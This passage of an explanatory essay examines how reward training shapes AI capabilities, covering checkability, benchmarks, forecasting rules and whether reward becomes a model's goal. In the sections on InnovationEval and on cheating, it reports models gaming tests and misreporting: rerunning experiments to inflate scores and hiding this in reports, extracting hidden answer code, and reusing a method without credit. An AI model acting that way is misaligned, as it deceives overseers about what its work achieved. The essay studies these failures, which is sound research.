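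Todd replies that checkability is a matter of degree. In Todd's view, the standard training methods still work when feedback is slow, though they take longer, and what models learn from checkable tasks also helps with other tasks. The transfer experiments give this last claim some support, since reinforcement learning on mathematics improved one model in other subjects. Todd also accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much more slowly, and settling it requires scores for the same skill over several years.

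### Four hard-to-check skills

Todd's evidence includes four tests. LMCA, or Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, comes from Redwood Research and contains over a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Both experts and the model being tested score each argument. TasteVal, by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), measures research taste, or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Harvey LAB consists of realistic legal tasks, and in Text Arena, people compare creative writing by different models.

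| Test | What the score measures | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Agreement with experts' ratings of arguments | Steady gains; level with experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues |
| TasteVal | Computing power that a model's experiments need to reach a given result | Efficiency doubling about every three months since December 2025 |
| Harvey LAB | Share of legal tasks completed | None for GPT-5.4 in March 2026; about 16% for GPT-6.2 in November |
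| Text Arena | People's preferences between models' texts | Steady gains by the best models, with one brief setback |

METR (2026) took LMCA seriously enough to include it among five tasks for evaluating Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. But LMCA measures how well a model judges arguments, and a model that judges well might still be unable to come up with a good one. The score also depends on which experts are chosen, so a model could score higher by learning their tastes. Todd cites similar results from another Redwood test, in which people grade models' comments on research notes. That test is closer to useful work, because the model has to find something worth pointing out.

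Todd's best evidence of rapid improvement comes from TasteVal. Models designed experiments for eight AI research tasks and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran every model's experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. If models' efficiency doubled every three months, they would have matched those experts less than four months earlier. However, each task came with a result to optimise. Research taste also includes deciding which result is worth pursuing, which is harder to score.

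The legal scores are harder to interpret. Gains on the separate parts of a task multiply, as in the earlier five-step example, so moderate progress on the parts can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. Todd also takes the March score from a page for version 1 of the benchmark and the November score from a page without that label, so the two models may not have taken the same test. Spending on AI for law roughly tripled in 2026, which suggests that lawyers find it useful but doesn't measure how good its work is.

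Text Arena is a limited test of creative writing because it measures almost exactly what preference training rewards. Higher ratings show that developers can improve writing even though no program can grade it, which counts against the idea that only checkable skills improve. They don't show whether the writing has improved in ways that raters overlook. Todd adds that readers in a New York Times quiz preferred AI text to passages by famous authors more than half the time, and that about 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated. Those books bring in about 10% of revenue, so on average each earns less than half as much as other books, though sales also depend on price, marketing and the author's reputation.

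These examples show that models improve at more than mathematics and code, but they don't establish a common two-year delay. Of the four, only LMCA has both a fixed human standard that models have yet to reach and a trend of about three years.

### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests a larger piece of research, inventing a training method that beats a strong existing one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results, for Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The method to beat was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

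Neither model came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it, apparently by adapting methods it already knew. Its method also slowed training. After similar amounts of time, and counting only legitimate changes, the model achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and relying on chance to produce a higher score. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The transcripts show that the models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and GPT-5.6 Sol omitted them from its report.

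Lack of ideas was only part of the problem. The training data of some newer models probably included the SDPO paper, but those models still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement it but abandoned the attempt after several disappointing experiments.

InnovationEval's final score is a number, so the task is checkable in the broad sense, but each check is slow, expensive and noisy, and that seems to matter a great deal. This fits Todd's view that checkability comes in degrees, but also shows how poorly models can do when a task is only somewhat less checkable. InnovationEval tests models against one paper, so another target might give a very different percentage. Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

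### A skill needs a score to have a trend

These records include a skill only after someone finds a way to score it. Scoring makes the skill easier to check, and developers can then use the test, or something like it, for training. Todd found few skills without rapid improvement, but such a search can't find skills that nobody has learned to measure, so there is no trend in those skills to support either side.

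Coarse scoring can also hide progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes asking 12 models from a three-year period to reproduce the same piece of research. The ability seemed to appear suddenly when attempts were scored only as useful or useless, but finer scores showed a steady rise that had begun years earlier. The first models' attempts were so far off that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, so the task would have looked impossible to check at the time.

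METR's test-design task may be a current example. Newsroom America reports that although METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before.

### What one general factor means

Statistical studies of many benchmarks ask whether models' abilities rise and fall together. Factor analysis starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test. It looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that account for most of the differences between models. With two factors, and with each test rescaled so that its average is zero, the score of model i on test j is approximately

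scoreᵢⱼ ≈ aⱼgᵢ + bⱼdᵢ

Here gᵢ and dᵢ are the model's levels on the two factors. The weights aⱼ and bⱼ, called loadings, measure how strongly the test reflects each factor. If every test has a large positive loading on the first factor, a model that does well on one test tends to do well on all of them, and researchers call the first factor a general factor.

Epoch AI found one general factor across benchmarks and a smaller second factor that separates developers. As an invented example, suppose a model's coding score is 0.9 times its general level plus 0.3 times its level on the second factor, and its mathematics score is 0.9 times the first minus 0.3 times the second. Two companies' models both have a general level of 1, but one is at +1 on the second factor and the other is at −1. They are equally strong overall, but the first scores 1.2 in coding and 0.6 in mathematics, and the second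 scores the reverse.

A strong general factor makes it possible to predict a model's score on one test from its scores on others. It also justifies summaries such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. For the mathematics index in its study of acceleration, Epoch AI used a related formula, in which the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

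The model's ability is θ, the question's difficulty is *b*, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. At *a* = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula from preference training, with the question's difficulty in place of the second answer's score. Because each model gets only one number for ability, the formula can rank models but can't describe how a model's ability varies across skills.

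A general factor doesn't show that models have one underlying ability, because it can appear even if no skill helps any other. If developers taught models law and coding separately and improved both every year, newer models would be better at both. The scores would then correlate across models, and factor analysis would find a general factor that mostly reflected release date. Differences in model size and budget can have the same effect.

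The second conclusion fails because factor analysis explains differences between models, and nearly all leading models go through similar stages of training. Suppose next-token prediction made every model 20 points worse at some task. The average score would fall by 20 points, but the differences between models would stay the same, so no factor would show the loss. To detect the effect of an objective, researchers need models trained on different objectives.

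The developer factor is more informative about training, since companies' choices seem to leave a recognisable pattern in their models. But it can't show which choices cause the pattern, because one company's models may share data, design and tools as well as rewards.

### Different rates of cheating

Models that all receive reward training can behave very differently. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the rates at which AI agents cheated in its tests. The rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, so models from the same company can differ nearly as much as models from different companies.

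Reward training alone therefore doesn't determine how often a model cheats. The rate could also depend on whether the training tasks had exploitable flaws, whether developers penalised cheating, or what the model had learned earlier. Gray Swan's figures don't distinguish between these causes. A model that rarely cheats may still aim for what its grader rewards, since it can do so within the rules. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, but Mowshowitz found it very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly.

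How often a model is found cheating also depends on the test conditions. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counted a model as cheating when it exploited bugs in the test or used a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but it warns that the wording of prompts can also affect the rate.

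Cheating can distort the evidence on checkable tasks, because a successful cheat looks like a pass. METR found that its estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating attempts. Suppose a model honestly completes half of a set of 16-hour tasks and passes another 15% by cheating. Under the simple curve, counting the cheats as successes would give it a horizon of about 30 hours instead of 16. Cheating could account for some of the apparent lead of checkable tasks, but it can't explain the proofs that Lean has verified.

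### Other explanations for the pattern

Mathematics and programming are easier than other work for a program to mark, but they also have large amounts of public text with worked solutions, and developers can generate more and discard whatever fails a check. A model might therefore improve faster at them because its data improved, even if the reward contributed little. The companies' secrecy makes this hard to rule out. METR had unusual access to internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors.

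Successive models also differ in size, computing power per answer and the tools they can use. Running code helps much more with programming than with philosophical argument, so better tools would widen the performance gap between the two even if training stayed the same. Companies also have commercial reasons to focus on software, whether or not it is easy to check.

The choice of benchmarks adds another bias. Tests that a program can score are easy to repeat on every new model, so they provide most of the long records. Tests that need expert judges are newer, smaller and less precise, so a real change in the rate of progress could easily go unnoticed. Developers could provide better evidence by having experts grade a model's work on the same hard-to-check tasks just before and just after RLVR, with the same tools and computing power per answer. If the model improved much less on these tasks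 than on checkable tasks of similar initial difficulty, that would be direct evidence that the rewards had made its abilities more uneven.

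## Forecasting a system's abilities and behaviour from its training

If training shapes what a model can do, someone who knows how a developer plans to train it should be able to predict some of its strengths and weaknesses. Several people have proposed rules for making these predictions. A good rule should predict later results, and it should be possible for some result to prove it wrong, since it is easy to write a rule that only describes what models already do well.

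### Rules about which tasks improve first

Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, argues that the best guide to which jobs computers will take over is now whether a program can check the result. In the 1980s, it was whether a programmer could spell out the steps. Karpathy describes a checkable task as one that a model can practise, which requires that the model can start a fresh attempt, make many attempts and have each one scored automatically. Karpathy expects rapid progress on such tasks, possibly beyond the best human experts. He expects slower progress on creative work, strategy and tasks that call for context and common sense, where the model depends on imitation or on skills carrying over from other training.

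The AI researcher Jason Wei had published a similar rule four months earlier, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Wei holds that the ease of training AI to solve a task is proportional to how well the task meets five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- a developer can check many solutions at once
- the check closely tracks the solution's quality
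- solutions can be ranked, not only passed or failed

Checking an answer can take much less time than producing it, as with a sudoku, or much more. A diet of bison and broccoli is quick to propose, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Preparation, such as writing an answer key or a set of tests in advance, can make a task easier to check.

By June 2026, models had improved much more slowly at operating ordinary websites and applications than at writing code, even though it is easy to check whether a model has ordered the right item from a website. That month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task must be "grindable" as well as easy to check, meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. A developer can make a thousand identical copies of a software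 project, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents sent through its checkout.

Karpathy's conditions already included fresh starts and large numbers of attempts, so Patel mainly shows how much they matter. GRPO, for instance, needs a problem that stays the same from one attempt to the next. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training took about 5.3 million attempts. If each attempt were a real task lasting a day, and 1,000 ran at once, the same training would take more than 14 years.

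Patel concedes that computer use may lag for other reasons. Pretraining includes less high-quality visual material, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. But Patel's explanation also implies that computer use should improve quickly once models can build faithful copies of applications such as Slack and Gmail for developers to train on. No such copy exists for winning a court case, running an election campaign or building a company, where the result may take years and nobody can rerun events with one decision changed.

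In 2026 Karpathy widened the original rule to cover what developers choose to train on. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, gives this rough formula for where a model's abilities should spike:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

A language model wrote that summary from Karpathy's earlier posts and the Sequoia Capital talk, and Karpathy read it before publication. The talk gave a simpler account, based on how checkable a task is and what laboratories care about. Karpathy wanted to explain why a model can rework a 100,000-line program but advises walking to a car wash 50 metres away to get the car washed.

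### Could any result prove these rules wrong?

All of these rules were first proposed to explain something people had already noticed. Wei's evidence was that AI had solved most of the benchmarks proposed so far, and that most of them were easy to check. But Wei also observes that a benchmark has to be easy to check to become popular, so most solved benchmarks would be easy to check even if checkability made no difference to training.

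The proofs of autumn 2026 are better evidence, because they came after both rules. Wei had forecast that any solvable problem meeting all five conditions would be solved in the next few years. Famous conjectures were settled even though they fit the last condition badly, since it is hard to rank failed proofs by how close they came. The word "solvable" makes the forecast hard to refute, because anyone can say that a problem still open in 2030 had no solution. A stricter test would set a deadline and use problems with known but unpublished solutions.

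Karpathy's 2025 rule is easier to refute, and some evidence already counts against its simplest form. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, even though a program scores it. This result fits the 2026 version if developers gave little attention to tasks of that kind, but outsiders rarely know how much attention a task received. If they infer neglect from a low score and attention from a high one, the formula will fit any result and so can't be used to forecast. It also has no units, and it may count the same thing twice, since Karpathy says laboratories favour some tasks because those tasks make money.

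Karpathy also says that almost everything can be made checkable to some extent, for instance by having a panel of language models judge writing. That makes it less clear which tasks should improve and which should lag. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* warns that verification might be harder than training the models. In a post about the talk, Karpathy (2026) wrote of his account, "Still not 100% satisfied with this".

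Outsiders could test the rule without any company's confidential information. Karpathy advises founders to look for valuable, checkable tasks that the laboratories have neglected and to train models on them. Researchers could collect 20 such tasks, have people rate how checkable and repeatable each one is, and then give an open model the same amount of reinforcement learning on each. If the ratings were unrelated to how much the model improved, the rule would have failed. Neglect could not explain the result, because every task would have received the same amount of training.

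Patel's prediction about computer use would be wrong if developers trained models on faithful copies of common applications and the models still lagged. Other forecasts happen to test Patel's condition. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects that in 2027 AIs will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. A game is much easier to restart a million times than a pile of laundry, so the condition suggests the games should come first. If the laundry came first, Patel would need to show that the robots had practised in a good simulator.

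These rules also depend on current training methods. Patel's condition matters because models need so many attempts to learn anything, and the same essay describes ways around that. In on-policy self-distillation, a model that has just spent a long session on a job becomes the teacher, and the original model is trained to match its predictions more closely. The teacher must have learned something useful during the session, but no program is needed to check the result. Patel also imagines models practising in simulations they build themselves, as the game-playing system EfficientZero does when it plays dozens of imagined games for each real step. If either method worked well on ordinary jobs, models might stop lagging on tasks that nobody can replay.

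### Why Patel's forecast changed

Until the summer of 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) instead forecasts that AIs will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

The main reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. Patel recalls that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2025 a model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 a system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

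Patel still thought that AI systems would learn checkable tasks first, but changed the forecast after deciding that AI research is one of those tasks. Toby Ord had objected that AI systems prove theorems but show little sign of asking deep questions or opening new fields. Patel accepts this about mathematics but argues that it matters much less for AI research, where a laboratory mostly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter, and can do without a theory of why.

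A reader, Cindy Wu, replied that someone first has to define a measure of progress that models can't game, and that this is most of the work. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) offers several measures, including a model's loss on text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematics problems it solves. Patel still calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit Patel's videos.

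The weak point of Patel's forecast is the condition added in June. Researchers can repeat a training run from the same starting point because it takes place inside a data centre, but a large run is slow and expensive. When Owen and Bye asked models to invent a training method, each check was costly and noisy, and the models did poorly. Small experiments are much cheaper, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat human experts at choosing them in TasteVal. The forecast therefore depends a good deal on how often results from small experiments hold in large ones. It includes dates, so it can be checked by the end of 2030.

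### Measuring the model before training it

These rules rank tasks the same way for every model, but a reward that helps one model a lot may barely help another, as the work on Countdown and on random rewards showed. In *Primitives and Paths*, Anqi Qu of the University of Oxford proposes taking two measurements of a model just before reinforcement learning to predict what the training will do.

One measure is how often the model already produces a complete solution. Qu calls this full-solution support, and it is close to what Chen and colleagues call coverage. Researchers estimate it by giving the model as many attempts as is practical, then reading some of the successes to check that they aren't lucky guesses.

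The other is whether the model can carry out each component of a solution when it doesn't have to choose or combine them. Researchers break a correct solution into steps and, for each step, give the model the intermediate result and tell it which operation to perform. If q₁ to qₘ are its success rates on the m steps, the score is the lowest of them:

component mastery = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₘ)

Qu uses the lowest score because one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution. A model with scores of 99%, 98% and 20% has an overall score of 20%.

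| Complete solutions | Components | What the model lacks | Expected effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes appear | Reliable | Consistency | Amplification: pass@1 rises a lot, pass@k at large k rises less |
| Almost never appear | Reliable | A way to combine the components | Both can rise if training ever finds a success; otherwise the model needs worked examples, easier problems or rewards for steps |
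| Almost never appear | Unreliable | At least one skill | Little, until other training supplies the skill |

A model might also solve a whole task while failing on its components. Qu treats this as a sign that something is wrong with the test. The model may be solving the problem another way, or it may have memorised the answers.

Researchers can find where a model gets stuck by giving it the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. If it succeeds in 2% of attempts alone but 80% when given the first step, its main difficulty is probably getting started.

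Ordinary accuracy can mislead, though it is simpler to measure. Qu cites a study by Kang and colleagues in which versions of a model that scored higher after supervised fine-tuning could end up worse after the same reinforcement learning. Pass@k at large k and loss on examples held back from training predicted the final results much better.

### Models that knew every part and still failed

Qu tested the scheme on three small models, using two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Starting from 48213, F gives 82134, and G then gives 12134. Applying G first and then F gives 82137. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G.

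Qu trained versions of each model on F alone or on F and G separately, then gave some of them 100 or 300 worked examples that mixed F and G. Every version then went through the same 150 GRPO updates, which rewarded an attempt only if every step was right. The table shows pass@1 on 150 new problems before and after GRPO, averaged over three runs.

| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
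|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, then 100 mixed examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

In the fourth row, all three models performed F and G almost perfectly when asked for one at a time, yet none solved any mixed problems in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then did not improve the two Qwen models. They never produced a complete solution on the test problems, so there was probably nothing for the reward to reinforce, but a hundred mixed examples were enough to change that.

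Gemma improved anyway. Qu later found in the training logs that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before GRPO began. The test set was too small to reveal this. If 0.3% of problems are solvable, a set of 150 has about a 64% chance of containing none of them. A set would need about 1,000 problems to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

The component test did less well. Models trained only on F and then on 300 mixed examples scored between 0% and 1% on G by itself, although they used G correctly inside some complete solutions, so the test missed a skill that the models could use only in context. Qu accepts that the experiments don't yet show that testing components improves a forecast based on complete solutions alone. Still, knowing both operations clearly helped, since 100 mixed examples produced large gains in models that had learned F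 and G but none in models that had learned only F.

Real tasks will be harder to forecast. A program can list every step of a digit puzzle, but a legal argument can be broken up in many ways, and the result of the component test depends on which way is chosen. Qu also has no principled way to decide how rare a solution must be before it counts as absent. The cut-off should depend on how many attempts the developer can run in training.

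### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer wants a model to convert times between New York and London. London is usually five hours ahead, but the two countries change their clocks on different dates, so for three or four weeks a year the gap is four hours. For example, at 21:30 in New York on 16 March 2027, it will be 01:30 on 17 March in London. The forecast covers only dates when the gap is four hours.

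It starts with what each stage of training rewards:

- **Pretraining** rewards predicting text about time zones. Most of that text uses the five-hour gap, so wrong answers should tend to be an hour late.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** rewards copying worked conversions. It can teach the method, but only if the examples include those weeks.
- **Preference training** rewards answers that raters choose, and few raters will look up when the clocks change.
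- **RLVR** rewards the correct time and date. It gives no credit for asking which city the user means when the question leaves it out.

Next, the forecaster gives the model from just before RLVR 64 attempts at each of 1,000 problems from the same source as the training problems. The forecaster also tests three component skills: finding how far each city's clock is from universal time on the given date, applying the difference, and changing the date after midnight. All the figures below are invented.

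| pass@64 on the whole task | Weakest component | Forecast for pass@1 | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 97% | RLVR alone raises it from 10% to at least 60% | It ends below 60% |
| 0% | 97% | RLVR alone leaves it below 5%; with 300 worked solutions first, it reaches at least 40% | Either part turns out wrong |
| 0% | 20% | RLVR alone leaves it below 5%; with the same 300 solutions first, it stays below 40% | Either part turns out wrong |

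The cut-offs are judgement calls, so the forecaster has to write them down before training starts, along with the number of training steps and of attempts per problem, and the program that checks the answers. Otherwise a failed forecast could always be blamed on too little training.

If the measurements match the top row and pass@1 rises to 85%, the forecast was right. Rewarding correct answers might not have caused the rise, though, because random rewards have also raised some Qwen models' scores. To check, the developer would need to train another copy of the model with random rewards and compare the two.

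The list of rewards can also be used to predict behaviour. Suppose that before RLVR the model asks for the missing city in 60% of questions that omit it, and that every RLVR problem names both cities. Training never rewards asking, so the rate should fall, say to below 50%. If it stayed at 60% or rose, the forecast would be wrong.

### Why the reward doesn't determine what a model pursues

That last prediction concerns a simple habit, but it is much harder to forecast what a model will try to achieve in a situation unlike its training. Suppose the answer key for the time problems is always right. A model that works out the true time and a model that works out what the key contains will get identical scores. Their answers differ only when something separates the true time from the expected answer, such as a note saying that the marking program always assumes a five-hour gap. Given that note,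 one model would answer 01:30 for 16 March and the other 02:30. The developer could not have known from the training scores which model it had.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made the general argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). At the time, many people expected a sufficiently capable system trained by reinforcement learning to pursue reward for its own sake. Turner calls such a system a reward optimizer, meaning that it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

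Turner's central point is that a reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at those moments are mostly about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. The robot may later learn that the button changes its behaviour, but training has never strengthened a habit of acting to get the button pressed. Turner adds that a robot which already aims to put rubbish away would have a reason to avoid pressing the button, since that could change its aim.

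Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that want reward, because training selects equally for everything that always accompanies the reward. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't organise their lives around that.

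According to Turner, the mathematical proofs that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward assume a learner that explores every possibility, but a real system that tried every action would quickly destroy itself.

Turner stated some of the essay's limits at the outset. Turner expected systems to care about reward to some degree, but not primarily, and allowed that training on many kinds of task might strengthen thoughts about reward, because reward is what those tasks have in common. Turner had also not yet analysed models that are pretrained first. A note from 2023 restricts the argument to methods that adjust a model's behaviour directly from its rewards. GRPO is one of these, so the argument applies to typical RLVR.

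According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question from 2024, the writer Gwern objected that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is strongest for systems that plan. For example, a chess program that searches ahead for the moves most likely to win is fairly literally pursuing the quantity it was trained on.

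*Two notions of a goal*, from 2025, separates the states an agent tries to bring about from the measure that shaped it in training. Once training stops, only the states it seeks guide its behaviour. In an agent that never stops learning, such as a person, the measure keeps shaping the agent while it pursues those states. The distinction would matter more for commercial models if they began to learn on the job, as Patel expects, because users' approval would keep changing them after release.

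Pretraining poses a more serious problem for Turner's original argument, which assumed that a system would form other aims before it understood reward. Language models already know about graders and tests when reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since dropped that assumption and now considers reward optimizers more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one by itself. Turner says a system would refute this prediction if, after ordinary training, it chose reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

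The experiments on o3 don't meet that standard, and neither do cases of models faking a pass on a test. A late version of o3 changed its behaviour to match what it believed its grader rewarded, but nobody showed that it would give up the task for the reward or tamper with the reward signal. The result still counts against the forecast that a model rewarded for correct work will simply care about correct work.

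Different aims can earn the same reward in training, so the training objective alone doesn't show which one a model has. To predict what the model will do in a new situation, a forecaster should list those aims and work out what each would lead it to do. Tests that separate the aims, such as giving the model opposite beliefs about the grader, can then narrow the list.

### What developers would have to disclose

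Karpathy complains that models come with no manual. A manual that allowed outsiders to make forecasts like these would need to cover more than a description of the training method:

- **The model just before reinforcement learning.** Without it, nobody outside can measure how often complete solutions appear or which components work.
- **A random sample of the training problems.** Gemma's few successes were on training problems, and the test problems gave no sign of them.
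- **The training budget.** This includes the attempts per problem, the number of steps and the limit on answer length, which together determine how rare a success can be and still get reinforced.
- **The reward.** Outsiders need the checking program or rubric, its known flaws, and the weight of each signal if there are several.
- **The division of effort.** Karpathy's 2026 formula can't be tested unless someone knows how much training each kind of task received.
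- **Versions from during training.** These let researchers see when a behaviour appeared and test what the model does when its beliefs about the grader change.

Companies have reason to keep much of this private, because training problems are expensive to make and publishing them would help competitors. But a developer could let an outside organisation run the measurements under a confidentiality agreement and publish only its dated forecasts before reinforcement learning starts. The developer would then publish the scores, including those on tasks where the forecast was wrong. For open models such as Olmo 3, whose developers already release versions from before and after RLVR, outsiders can practise on past training runs, provided they write down their forecasts before looking at the results.
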